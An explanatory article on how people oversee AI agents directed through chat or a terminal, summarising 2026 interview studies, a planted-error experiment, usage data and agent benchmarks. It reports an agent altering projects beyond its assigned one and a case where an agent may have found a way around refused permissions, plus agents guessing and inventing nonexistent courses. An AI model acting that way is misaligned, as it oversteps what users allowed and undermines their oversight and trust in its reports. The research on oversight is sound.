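# Delegating computer tasks to AI agents through chat: usability and oversight for people who do not program

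## What changes when an agent is directed by chat instead of a terminal

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out a task by operating software as a person would. It reads a screen, a web page or a folder of files, and then clicks, types or runs commands. For example, an agent can tidy a messy folder itself, where a chatbot would explain how to do it. Since 2025, several companies have sold these agents to people who direct them in ordinary language and may never have programmed.

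The agent works in a loop. It reads the current state of the page or files, a language model picks an action, the computer executes it, and the agent reads again to see what changed. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes a typical run in which the agent opens a page in a browser, downloads a file, alters it with a typed command, and views the result in the browser. The loop continues until the model marks the task as finished or the agent needs something from the person, such as an answer or a login. Each step starts from the result of the previous one, so an early mistake can affect every later step.

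Many programmers direct their agents from a terminal, a text window where they type commands and read the output, errors and file changes. Other people mostly use a chat window. Either way, the agent shows some record of its work, called a trace, which may consist of commands, plan steps, screenshots or a closing summary. Oversight is a person's ability to notice what the agent does, judge it, and change or stop it in time. It depends heavily on the trace. Two people who see different traces can come away with quite different knowledge of what happened, even if the same software did the same thing to the same files.

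### How agents reached people who do not program

OpenAI's first agent for a general audience, Operator, appeared in early 2025 as a research preview. It could scroll, click and type on websites but was poor at long analysis. In July 2025 OpenAI merged it with a research tool to make ChatGPT agent, which had its own virtual computer with two browsers and a terminal. Users picked "agent mode" from a menu and described the task. Neither product caught on widely. The Decoder's *Anthropic lets Claude take control of your desktop* argued that agents confined to the browser, with OpenAI's as its example, had not been reliable enough to do so.

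Anthropic approached the same audience starting from a tool for programmers. Claude Code, which runs in the terminal, was meant for writing software, but Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) reports that developers quickly began using it for almost everything else. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison had been saying the same for some time. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* (2026), he describes Claude Code as a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool, because it can do any computer task that code or terminal commands can do, which is nearly all of them, if the user knows how to ask. In his view, it lacked an interface without the terminal and a name that would not scare away people who do not program.

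Claude Cowork, released on 12 January 2026, supplied both. The user gave it a folder and a request, and it could read, edit and create files in that folder. After trying it, Willison described Cowork as Claude Code in "a less intimidating default interface", with a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach) already set up. It was first available on Macs to subscribers to the most expensive individual plan, and within a month it was available on Windows and on every paid plan. In March 2026 Anthropic added direct control of the Mac desktop as a fallback for programs that Claude had no dedicated connection to.

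Microsoft and OpenAI followed within months. Microsoft opened Copilot Cowork, which sends emails, schedules meetings and writes documents inside Microsoft 365, to members of its Frontier early-access program at the end of March, according to *Microsoft Unveils Copilot Cowork and Researcher Agent Upgrades* (Mousicos, 2026). It made the product generally available on 16 June, according to *Microsoft makes Copilot Cowork open to everyone* (Moore, 2026). OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, which uses the technology of its coding agent, Codex, on 9 July. Its launch post, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (OpenAI, 2026), reports that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users and that more than 1 million people used it for work outside software development. So OpenAI, like Anthropic, repackaged a programmers' tool that people were already using for other work.

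Some of these names have since changed. Operator and ChatGPT agent are gone, and OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* now directs readers to ChatGPT Work. Copilot Cowork keeps its name. Claude Cowork is now mostly a set of abilities inside Claude. Anthropic merged it with the ordinary chat on 16 September 2026 but kept Claude Code as a separate product, as Wheatley reported in *Anthropic brings Cowork directly inside Claude's chat interface* (2026). The merger reached large organisations in October, and accounts that do not have it yet still show Cowork as an option beside Chat. Desktop control remains a research preview. OpenAI similarly plans to merge the Chat and Work tabs of its desktop app while keeping Codex separate, according to the-geek.ru's *OpenAI объединит Чат и Work в настольном приложении ChatGPT*. It has also launched Dots, which are agents with ongoing responsibilities and a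 virtual computer of their own. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI розширила доступ до Dots* (2026) reports that OpenAI has extended them to the cheaper Plus plan and to Europe.

The mergers matter for oversight because people no longer have to choose "agent mode" or the Cowork tab, a step that made it clear they were starting a delegation. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026) explains that every conversation in the merged product begins as a chat, and Claude carries on in the cloud when a task needs code or files. Microsoft has kept a visible step. According to its *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026), the Copilot app recognises when a request calls for more than an answer and offers to move it to Cowork, which at least tells the person that the kind of work is about to change.

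### What each window shows

An agent directed by chat can still run shell commands, the kind typed in a terminal. Anthropic's help page *Get started with Claude Cowork* says that Cowork has the same architecture as Claude Code and runs these commands on Anthropic's servers. The person's main view no longer shows the commands.

| In a terminal | What a reader can learn from it | Usual counterpart in a chat window |
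|---|---|---|
| The exact command | Which files, which operation, which options | A plan step in plain words, sometimes with the command in a panel that opens on a click |
| Output | What the command returned, such as a list of files | A progress line or a tick |
| Error messages | What failed, and often where | A sentence in the reply, if the agent mentions the failure |
| File differences | Each line added or removed | The finished file, ready to open |
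| Version history | Earlier states, which one can restore | Nothing, unless the place where the files are stored keeps old versions |

The last row makes the terminal look a little better than it is. Version history comes from a separate program, usually Git, which programmers normally use for their code but hardly anyone uses for a downloads folder. A terminal user who has not set it up has no more history than a chat user.

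OpenAI's desktop app offers both kinds of view. For Codex users, the launch post lists editing inside file differences and a side panel for reviewing proposed code changes. For Work users, it lists following progress, answering questions, changing direction and approving important actions. OpenAI presumably made the reasonable guess that people who do not program do not want to read file differences.

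Some chat products hide more of an agent's work than others, and Cowork began as one of the more open ones. Willison's screenshots from January show a sidebar with a progress list, the selected folder and the working files, and an expanded panel in the conversation with the exact command. Cowork has since moved to the cloud and merged with chat, so its layout may now be different. For work on websites, a chat product can show more than a terminal does. ChatGPT agent narrated its steps on the screen and let the person take over the browser. People who don't program can follow an agent filling in a web form because they have filled in similar forms themselves.

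Willison's own test is the clearest example of what an exact command adds. He asked Cowork to look at blog drafts he had *started* in the last three months and find the ones closest to publication. The command it ran listed files with three particular endings that had been *modified* in the last 90 days. It would therefore include a draft begun two years ago and edited last week, and miss one begun last week and saved as a Word document. The mismatch seems to have done no harm here, and Willison's post doesn't mention it. But someone reading the command could have caught it before the agent ran 44 web searches based on that list.

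Some mistakes would not show up in a terminal either. One of the three drafts Cowork recommended was a set of upgrade instructions that had already been published elsewhere and that Willison had never meant for his blog. Commands, errors and file differences would not have revealed this, because they show only what the agent did to the files. Judging the recommendation takes someone who knows the drafts.

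### One folder, two interfaces

Stefan Wolpers, who trains project teams, is close to the intended customer for these products. He gave up command lines after DOS 6.23 and finds the terminal intimidating. In *Claude Cowork* (2026), he describes giving Cowork a folder of 142 prompts he had collected for a course, saved as text snippets with inconsistent names and no structure. He asked Cowork to tidy the folder and pointed it to the course curriculum.

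Cowork read the folder and the curriculum, then asked whether he wanted reorganised folders, an index, or both. He chose both. It proposed converting all 142 files to Markdown (a plain text format), sorting them by use, tagging them in a master index, and matching each one to a course module, and he approved the plan. Partway through, he got an error message saying the service was overloaded, so he waited and tried again, and Cowork resumed. At the end he had an index and 10 folders containing 128 converted prompts, and the original folder was unchanged. His own work consisted of making one request, answering three questions and approving the plan.

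Programmers giving Claude Code the same job in a terminal would probably have had the same conversation, since the two products share their foundations. But they would also have seen the folder listing, the conversion script, and its output as it ran. Wolpers's plan covered 142 files and the result 128, and he does not say what happened to the other 14. They could have been duplicates, empty, or lost when the job was interrupted. The terminal might have shown which, since conversion scripts often print a line when they skip a file.

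### An illustration: two overwritten files

In a hypothetical version of Wolpers's case, the agent renames his original files instead of copies, and the folder contains two pairs of snippets with nearly the same name but different text. The agent gives both files in each pair the same new name, so renaming the second overwrites the first, leaving 140 of the 142 files.

Overwritten files can be easy to miss in a terminal too. The standard rename command on Macs and Linux normally replaces an existing file of the same name without any message. If the agent has written out all 142 renames, two of the new names each appear twice, and a patient reader could spot them. If it has written a short script that works out the names as it runs, the duplicates don't appear in the text. A listing of the folder afterwards would show 140 names. If the folder were tracked with Git, the user would see 140 renamed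 files and two deleted ones, all recoverable. Without Git, the user would know more than a chat user about how the files vanished but would be no better able to recover them.

The chat window would show a plan to rename 142 prompts by module and topic, a tick beside that step, and a summary saying that the prompts are now sorted into 10 folders. All of this would be accurate, but it would not show that any prompts were lost. If the summary said "140 prompts", someone who remembered the 142 might wonder. A live view would not help, because the agent changes the files without opening them on a screen. The person could not count on a warning either. Anthropic promises on its help page that Claude will ask permission before permanently deleting any file, but the page does not mention overwriting.

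In the real case, the untouched original folder protected Wolpers, because he could compare it with the result before he deleted anything. This protection didn't depend on the trace, so it would have worked equally well for someone who had read none of it.

### Three ways oversight can fail

Sometimes the interface does not show the information the user needs. The chat user in the illustration cannot discover the overwritten files from the plan, the tick or the summary, however carefully they read. Terminals can have the same problem, as in the example of the script with computed names. The solution is for the software to display more or to run checks automatically, such as counting the files before and after.

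In other cases the information is on the screen but the person cannot interpret it. Willison noticed an odd folder path in Cowork's first command and inferred that the agent was working in a sealed-off environment, which told him roughly how far it could reach. The same path would probably mean nothing to someone who last used a command line in DOS. At launch, Anthropic used its safety tips to ask users to monitor Claude for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection, meaning text in a web page or file that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction from its user. Willison thought this was unfair to ask of people who do not program, and he has a point, because they would need to know what ordinary actions look like to recognise a suspicious one. Showing them more detail does not help. A plain-language explanation would, but the agent itself usually writes it, so the person ends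 up judging the agent's work by the agent's own description.

People may also never read information they could easily understand. Comparing 142 with 128 doesn't require a terminal. Willison's command came with a plain English description of what it would do, which was to find files "modified in the last 90 days", but the mismatch with his request passed without comment. The way these products are promoted also comes close to encouraging inattention. Anthropic invites users to describe an outcome, step away and come back to finished work, and scheduled tasks run with none of the person's devices online. Wolpers concludes that delegation requires letting go of the need to supervise every step. Showing more information can make the problem worse because it gives people more to skip. Skill at the terminal doesn't prevent it either. Willison can read every command, but he admits to a habit of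 running Claude Code with its permission requests switched off.

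## How well technical users oversee agents

Willison's habit of switching off permission requests makes it harder to say how much oversight people lose by working through a chat window. It is fairer to compare chat users with real engineers than with an imaginary one who reads each command, checks each changed line and stops the agent at its first wrong turn. Four studies from 2026 suggest that engineers put most of their effort into planning and into reviewing the result, watch the agent at work less than one might expect, and miss many errors that they had the means to find.

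### Before, during and after a run

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise coding agents. All but one used agents at least several times a week. The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds of oversight work, two of which happen before the agent starts.

Users can control an agent in advance through settings and standing instructions. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another maintained a file that explains the project to the agent, and called it his most important asset. Others kept the default settings. Several felt they had little control over how the agent worked. The researchers think this was partly because most of them steered it with prompts and neglected the standing instructions.

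In joint planning, the developer and the agent draft a plan, and the developer corrects it and splits the task into pieces small enough to test separately. When an agent kept misunderstanding, one developer wrote the crucial lines of code himself and added them to the plan. The developers planned this carefully because changing a design is easier than changing finished code. They found it hard to judge how much detail to include. An agent guesses at anything the plan leaves out, and one developer had learned that it may guess differently a few hours later in the same project.

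The developers rarely monitored the agent live, and most never made a point of looking at its reasoning while it worked. On production code they usually gave it small tasks that took a minute or less, so there was little to watch. When they noticed trouble during a run, it was often from a rough sign, such as the agent taking unusually long. Redirecting a confused agent worked poorly, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

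The developers talked more about reviewing an agent's work afterward than about any other kind of oversight. They read file differences, ran tests and sometimes asked a second AI model to assess the work. How thoroughly they did this depended on the stakes. One developer read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent work freely on a demo. Reading code they had not written was slow, and one developer spent quite some time working out how to change a font size. They might also have to repeat the review after each correction, because the agent could have changed other things while fixing the fault.

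Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied a larger and more recent sample in *Let the Agent Do It?*, with slightly different results. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions and oversight, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, 52% said they check the result at the end, and 51% said they set limits in advance. Respondents could choose several answers, and 40% also said they let the agent run with little monitoring.

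The 69% and the earlier finding that developers rarely watch can both be true, because people who only glance at the screen now and then can still stop an agent "when necessary". The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues also date from the summer of 2025, and longer tasks leave more time to step in. Neither team observed anyone at work, so both results depend on what people remember and are willing to admit.

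### Which requests get a careful reading

Coding agents often show confirmation prompts, which ask the user to approve or reject a proposed action before the agent carries it out. These prompts give technical users their clearest chance to check the exact command. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read these requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. In response to a different question, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions. Some respondents apparently consider themselves attentive even though they don't claim to read each request carefully.

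Technical users read agents' requests selectively, and mostly with good reason. About three quarters look more closely at a request to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% do so for a request they did not expect. Nearly all are more willing to allow an action that only reads files. Most would never give an agent sensitive data (62%) or full administrator rights over the computer (56%). Only a quarter said they focus on the command or title of a request, and slightly more check which file it names.

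Someone who has never opened a terminal could follow most of these rules if the prompt named the file and clearly showed whether the agent would read, change or delete it. Technical knowledge helps more with unusual cases, such as a command whose effect is not obvious from its name.

Repeated requests cause approval fatigue even in people who understand what they are approving. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests began to look alike. Another said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

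An agent may go beyond its task even when the user approves the right actions. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others, which its permissions allowed. Another refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. The requests eventually stopped and the work continued, but the interviewee could not tell whether the agent had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals.

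Such cases may explain why 63% of survey respondents had doubted whether an agent was really doing what it claimed, even though 73% said they fully understood what their agents did. Asked what they would like to have, 58% chose a lasting record of the agent's activity. This is surprising because they are supposed to have one already. A terminal does print commands and output, but the text scrolls past, work handed to secondary agents may not appear, and one interviewee found the history hard to check afterwards.

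### Shortcuts in review

Faced with more material than they can read, developers economise. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts that their interviewees used when reviewing finished work.

Some technical users treated the plan as a description of what the agent had done. One developer said that he looks at the plan, objects if he dislikes something, and doesn't care what happens in between. This saves a lot of reading, but it works only if the agent kept to the plan. A chat user who approves a plan and later opens the finished file makes much the same assumption and has less opportunity to check it.

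Many technical users treated passing tests as proof that the code was right. A software test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, so a pass shows only that the program handles that input. One developer argued that people could stop reading an agent's code if the tests fully captured what the product manager or designer wanted, but he added that a human must then take full responsibility for the tests. Such tests are hard to write because someone has to think of every case that matters. If the agent also writes the tests, it can build the same misreading of the request into both the code and the tests.

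Developers also commonly skimmed names, summaries and the agent's explanations for anything that looked out of place. Skimming can catch an unnecessary function or a missing file, but is less likely to catch a wrong calculation inside a function that belongs there.

The remaining shortcut was to trust the agent's work in unfamiliar areas. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He read every line and thought it looked right, but admitted that he could not judge Go code. Much like someone who does not program, he had a complete record of the work but lacked the knowledge to find faults in it.

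The researchers argue that these habits are necessary because agents produce more than anyone can inspect. That seems fair, since a developer who checked everything would gain little by delegating. But interviews cannot show how often these shortcuts let errors through. Measuring that requires planting errors and counting how many people catch them.

### Activity, confidence and errors caught

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, did this. They began by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI, who described accepting plausible answers without much thought and sometimes realising it only afterwards. One had been jolted into checking more carefully after an AI cited an article that did not exist. The researchers then designed an experiment to separate three things that are easy to confuse:

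- Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked, measured by their own ratings of confidence and thoroughness.
- Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to check, such as inspecting code, rereading the requirements or running examples.
- Effective oversight is whether they find the error and fix it.

The 36 participants were aged 19 to 35 and all knew at least basic Python, a programming language. Each completed six short tasks for what appears to be a gym's booking software, using a coding agent that the researchers controlled. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks. In two others it made a visible error, which caused the automatic checks to fail with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two it made a silent error, which produces no error message and leaves a plausible result. The checks passed, so participants could find the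 error only by reading the code, thinking about the requirements or trying suitable examples.

The participants worked in a desktop program that offered the main advantages of a terminal, since they could see the code in an editor and run it on their own inputs. The researchers had also told them that the checks covered only basic functions. Even so, they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent errors with a usable result, or 39%. The researchers give no detection rate for the visible errors but report that participants identified them readily. Participants had to get the checks to pass before moving on, so they could hardly overlook these errors.

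The silent errors went unfixed for several reasons. Participants did six tasks, three in each round.

| Stage reached in tasks with a silent error | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the error from that evidence | 11 | 19 |
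| Fixed it | 9 | 17 |

Two further errors, one in each round, were fixed by other routes.

One task was to add up a gym member's charges and refunds. The agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work would not necessarily reveal the error. Trying a cancelled charge was sensible, but it tested a different rule. A charge followed by an equal refund would show the error, because the balance should be zero, but the person still had to notice that the number was wrong. In five tasks, participants produced evidence that exposed an error but did not realize what it meant.

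Almost everyone did some extra checking, so whether participants checked predicted little about who would succeed. Confidence was an even weaker predictor. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants failed to fix the silent error, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Self-reported thoroughness was a slightly better predictor, as the same person tended to report more thorough checking on a task where they caught the error than on one where they missed it. Successful tasks also took longer, averaging 10.8 minutes against 5.8 for unsuccessful ones, and participants spent more of that time not typing. They may have been reading or thinking, but the recordings can't confirm it.

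Programming skill made a substantial difference. Participants who called themselves beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39%, and even advanced programmers only 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so people do not seem to learn this kind of checking just by delegating a lot. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, who fixed roughly 2 of 12 errors and 8 of 14. A few different outcomes would change those percentages a good deal, but the direction is believable.

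The overall rate of 39% depended heavily on the task, so it should not be taken as typical of programmers. Nine of 12 participants caught the refund error, but only one of 12 caught an error in a task about class schedules. In that task, the code used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", so it merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended. Average confidence was about the same on both tasks. A receptionist who had never seen Python might well have spotted the scheduling error by looking at a timetable with two back-to-back classes. Finding an error like this takes some knowledge of the work and a well-chosen example, and reading code is only one way to find it.

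Participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They saw their results between rounds, and one said that failing a task despite feeling sure of it suggested there might be traps. In the second round, participants checked more relevant things and understood the results better, though the table shows that they did not check more often. Practice may explain some of the improvement. People at work are seldom told which errors they missed, so they may have less opportunity to learn this way.

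People may also pay closer attention for a while after a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came directly after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. If the pattern is real, an agent that is usually right would be harder to supervise than one that fails often, because each success makes the next check seem less necessary.

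### What usage records add

The experiment measured how effective oversight was in an artificial setting. Usage records cover real work on a very large scale, but they show only what happened, not whether the oversight was effective. The main example is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyzes millions of interactions with Claude Code and with Anthropic's models through its programming interface.

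As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions rise from about 5% of work steps to around 9%, which suggests that users still pay attention after they stop approving each action.

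Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users supervise differently. People who approve each action can object before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while people who have turned on automatic approval must interrupt the agent to change anything. If one person refuses a request once in 20 steps and another presses stop once in 20 steps, they have intervened equally often, but the second person's correction may be the only one recorded as an interruption. The rate of interruptions can therefore rise without any change in how closely people supervise.

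Other explanations are possible. Anthropic points out that Claude Code asks for manual approval by default, so part of the increase may come from people changing the settings to match their preference for more independence as they learn what Claude can do. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who gave up after ten. They probably give the agent longer and harder tasks, which could give them more reasons to interrupt. One percentage is a share of sessions and the other is a share of steps, so they do not show that the extra interruptions came in the sessions with automatic approval.

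These figures also don't show whether the interruptions were warranted. A person might stop an agent because it is about to make a serious mistake, because it is slow, or because they have remembered something they forgot to mention. The most important missing figure is how often the agent went wrong and nobody stopped it. A 9% interruption rate would be excellent if it covered nearly all the errors, and worrying if it covered a tenth of them. Periods without typing are just as hard to interpret. In the experiment, people who fixed silent errors spent more of their time not typing, but in a usage record, someone reading carefully looks the same as someone who is away from the computer.

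### Does a terminal guarantee oversight?

The best argument for the terminal is that it shows exact commands and file differences and lets people run the result, so they can catch errors that a summary would hide. In the experiment, nearly all the successful fixes came after participants had produced their own evidence, and skilled programmers did better than beginners. Participants would probably have caught fewer errors without the code and the means to run it.

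Having the code open in front of them did not guarantee that participants would correct it, and they failed to fix 43 of the 71 silent errors. Everyone used the same program, so the gap between beginners and advanced programmers must have come from skill, or from something that goes with skill, rather than from what was on the screen. A panel of commands would give a chat user the evidence but not the ability to judge it, and an engineer in a hurry might not look at it.

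Engineers also use some of the terminal's advantages much more than others. They use its exact records, mainly after the agent has finished. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 74% said that they review the agent's changes by hand and 67% that they look at its logs or reasoning. But 42% sometimes stop reading the reasoning early or skip it because they are tired, short of time or faced with too much of it. Engineers pay even less attention to output that scrolls past during a run and to the exact command in a familiar confirmation prompt.

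Programmers use tests constantly, and tests are probably their greatest practical advantage. A test can check a result in seconds without anyone having to stay alert while it runs. Tests are also the advantage people are most likely to overrate. One participant in the experiment ran the tests and the required checks, saw both pass, and assumed the solution was correct. Hardly anyone has an equivalent way to check a tidied folder or a completed booking.

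Reversing an agent's actions requires the least from the user. One interviewee in the permissions study relied on backups and Git to make an agent's mistakes recoverable, and the researchers found that people consider whether they can undo an action when deciding whether to allow it. Someone who can restore an earlier version can recover from an error they missed at first, provided that they notice it eventually and the agent has not sent or published anything in the meantime.

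Chat users don't lose much when the window leaves out the live stream of commands, since working engineers seldom read it. Losing tests and earlier versions matters more, because engineers depend on both and can use them without watching the agent work. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect people with less technical knowledge to find oversight harder than their interviewees did. This is plausible, and the results by programming skill suggest the same, but even the beginners in that experiment could write simple scripts.

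These figures cannot be compared directly with results from people who do not program. Twelve of the 17 developers in the first interview study worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. The survey relied on volunteers describing their own habits, and the experiment used short Python tasks with planted errors. A study of people booking travel or sorting documents would involve different tasks, errors and criteria for success. If its participants caught 30% of the errors, the difference from 39% would not measure the effect of working without a terminal. To measure that effect, researchers would have to give both groups the same task with the same errors, and vary the interface independently of the users' skill.

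## Choosing and stating the task

An agent asked to "sort out my travel refund" has only that sentence and whatever it can find in the person's email and files. A friend who had been on the trip would already know which flight the airline cancelled, what it cost, and that a voucher would be no use. To do the job properly, the agent needs to know the goal, any limits such as a sum or a deadline, the person's preferences, what it must not do, and what counts as finished. If the person leaves something out, the agent often guesses, and no one may notice until someone checks the result.

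Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues drafted a plan together with the agent, and even they found it hard to judge how much detail to include. People who do not program must do the same work, usually in an empty text box and with less idea of what the software can do.

### What to delegate

Delegating saves effort only if describing the task and checking the result take less work than doing it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gives setting an alarm as an example of a job that may be too simple to justify controlling an agent closely. Wolpers's folder of 142 prompts was a much better candidate for delegation. Sorting it by hand would have been slow, he could describe the job briefly, and he could easily recover from mistakes because his originals were untouched.

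Marketing gives people little help with this choice. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, reviewed 102 products sold as AI agents, which they found through online directories and web searches. They left out tools for specialists, such as code editors for programmers, and sorted the rest by what the sellers promised:

- Orchestration agents operate other software for the person, for example to enter data or fill in forms.
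- Creation agents produce documents in a set format, such as slide decks and websites.
- Insight agents search for information, analyse it and make recommendations.

Many products did more than one of these things. Nearly all (98) retrieved information, 36 offered some kind of automation, and only 18 operated an interface directly. A buyer therefore can't tell from the word "agent" whether a product can book a flight or only suggest one.

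### How often agents finish the job

Agents have become good at short computer tasks, but they still fail to complete most long ones. The best evidence is *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 test tasks that XLANG Lab and its collaborators published in June. The tasks imitate everyday and professional work, and half would take a skilled person more than about 1.6 hours.

The researchers scored each agent in two ways. Full completion counts a task only if the final result passes every check. Partial credit also rewards unfinished work, using an average of 27 checkpoints per task. *RSIAgent* (2026), a later paper that uses the same tests, gives the formulas. If each of N tasks gets a score s between 0 and 1, then:

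- full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / N
- partial credit = 100 × (sum of all the scores) / N

An agent that completes two of ten tasks perfectly and scores 0.4 out of 1 on the other eight has a full completion rate of 20% and an average score of 52% with partial credit. The best real result was similar.

| Agent's model, June 2026 | Full completion | Partial credit | Approximate cost per task |
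|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 |

Opus 4.8 left almost four fifths of the tasks unfinished and earned an average of about 43% of the credit on those. Partial work is more useful for some tasks than for others. A half-sorted folder saves someone half the sorting, but a refund claim with the wrong amount may be worse than no claim. People can take more risk with an agent when each part of the job is useful by itself.

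GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did better on shorter tasks, but still completed only 20–24% of those that take a person less than 45 minutes. They completed none of those that take more than 163 minutes. Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on an earlier version of the benchmark, where a typical task takes a person about two minutes. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long the tasks were.

How easy a task feels to a person is also a poor guide to how easy it will be for an agent. Of the tasks a person could do in under half an hour, 11% were easy for the agents and 44% were hard. On one travel-booking site, a pop-up kept moving around the page. A person would close it without thinking, but the agents worked from occasional screenshots, so the button had moved by the time they clicked.

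These figures probably understate what agents can do for an ordinary customer today, because XLANG Lab designed the tasks to be difficult and AI companies have released newer models since June. Among the newer results, *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), from August, covers all 108 tasks, but *RSIAgent*, from September, covers only the 82 that work offline, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

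How the agents failed is more useful to someone writing a request than their scores. They clicked and wrote code competently, but they dropped conditions stated in the request, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. One task, an expense claim, closely resembles the travel refund. The agent had to read the employer's rules, pick the right amount out of messy receipts, compare emails with bank records, react to a new email partway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. Opus 4.7 gathered much of the evidence but had lost some exact details of the daily allowances and attachments by the time it submitted the claim. A clear request can supply missing information, but the agent may no longer be following it two hundred steps later.

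### What first-time users found difficult

Shome and colleagues also watched 31 people use agents for the first time, 20 of whom already used generative AI daily or almost daily. In an hour-long video call, each person attempted two tasks while thinking aloud, with 20 minutes per task. They used OpenAI's Operator or Manus, another general-purpose agent with its own browser and terminal. The researchers had prepared three tasks: plan a three-day holiday with flights and accommodation, make slides for a ten-minute talk, and decide how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

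Most participants got a reasonable result and liked the experience. On the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored out of 100, average ratings ranged from 69 for making slides with Operator to 91 for making them with Manus. But the researchers had chosen tasks they knew were doable, and the interviewer stepped in when a tool seemed broken. Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one malfunction. Some of the enthusiasm may also have come from the novelty of the tools.

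The researchers identified five barriers. One was that people did not know what the agents could do, which made it hard to know what to ask for. Some typed only the first step, intending to add the rest later, and the agent treated that step as the whole task. Others felt that their first message had to be perfect, a nervous approach the researchers call "prompt gambling".

Agents also acted as if users already trusted them, before showing that they were competent. One man planning a holiday noticed that the agent never asked whether he wanted one bed or two, or a room overlooking the pool. He would probably have been just as wary of a human travel agent who booked a room without asking.

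Another barrier was that the agents did not adapt to how different people like to work. Some participants wanted to make their own plan and use the agent to check it, while others wanted a finished product. A participant who asked for slides about bats got photographs with very little text, as if he were an expert who could explain them. He knew little about bats and would have liked to say so at the start.

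Participants found communicating with the agent tiring. Manus produced its log faster than they could read it, and one participant called the output "non-stop spewing". They also struggled to put their wishes into words. Choosing a flight involves the time of day, the number of stops and frequent-flyer miles, and how much someone cares about one of these often depends on the others. A person looking at a list of flights can weigh these factors without stating a rule, but in a chat they have to remember all of them in advance and explain how they fit together.

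The main mental burden of a chat window is remembering what to specify. A hotel's booking form has a box for the number of beds, which reminds people to give it. An empty text box looks simpler than the form but has no such reminders.

The last barrier was that agents did not detect their own limits. Operator kept trying to use slide-making websites it could not control, and often froze without an error message. Some participants blamed their computer's security settings or their own ignorance, and several kept rewording their prompts. In the budgeting task, Manus recommended courses that did not exist.

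These agents date from 2025, and Operator is no longer available. Freezing and inventing courses are mostly problems of model ability, so they may well be less common now, although the guessing in *OSWorld 2.0* suggests that agents still don't reliably detect when a task is beyond their ability. Uncertainty about what to ask for, differences in working style and the effort of communicating depend more on people and interfaces. Even a better model can't infer that someone wants two beds if nothing in their files mentions it. Trust depends on both the model, which has to detect that it needs to ask about the beds, and the product, which has to make asking easy.

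The participants were probably better prepared than many customers. They all lived in the United States, and most had degrees and plenty of practice with chatbots. Someone with less experience might find it even harder to phrase a request.

The researchers made six recommendations for designers:

- Learn about the person's skills and preferences, preferably by offering choices when they become relevant.
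- Give agents a better sense of their own limits, so that they change course or ask for help when stuck.
- Adapt the display to the task and the person, and keep minor details out of the way.
- Let people take control during planning as well as during the work.
- Accept more than free text, for example through templates, lists of options or a demonstration of the task.
- Let people make small corrections to a result without redoing all of it.

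The researchers did not build or test these ideas. Templates and lists of options seem the most promising for people who do not program, because they again remind users what to specify. A user who sees a blank line marked "Number of beds" can decide whether to fill it in, rather than leaving the number out by accident.

### When people want the agent to ask

An agent can also provide this reminder by asking a clarifying question. To do this well, it has to notice that a request is ambiguous, judge whether the difference matters, and ask before it acts. In early reviews of Cowork, it did this well for Wolpers, asking whether he wanted new folders, an index or both, which is much easier to answer than "How should I organise this?" But when Willison asked for drafts he had "started", Cowork searched for ones he had "modified" without telling him.

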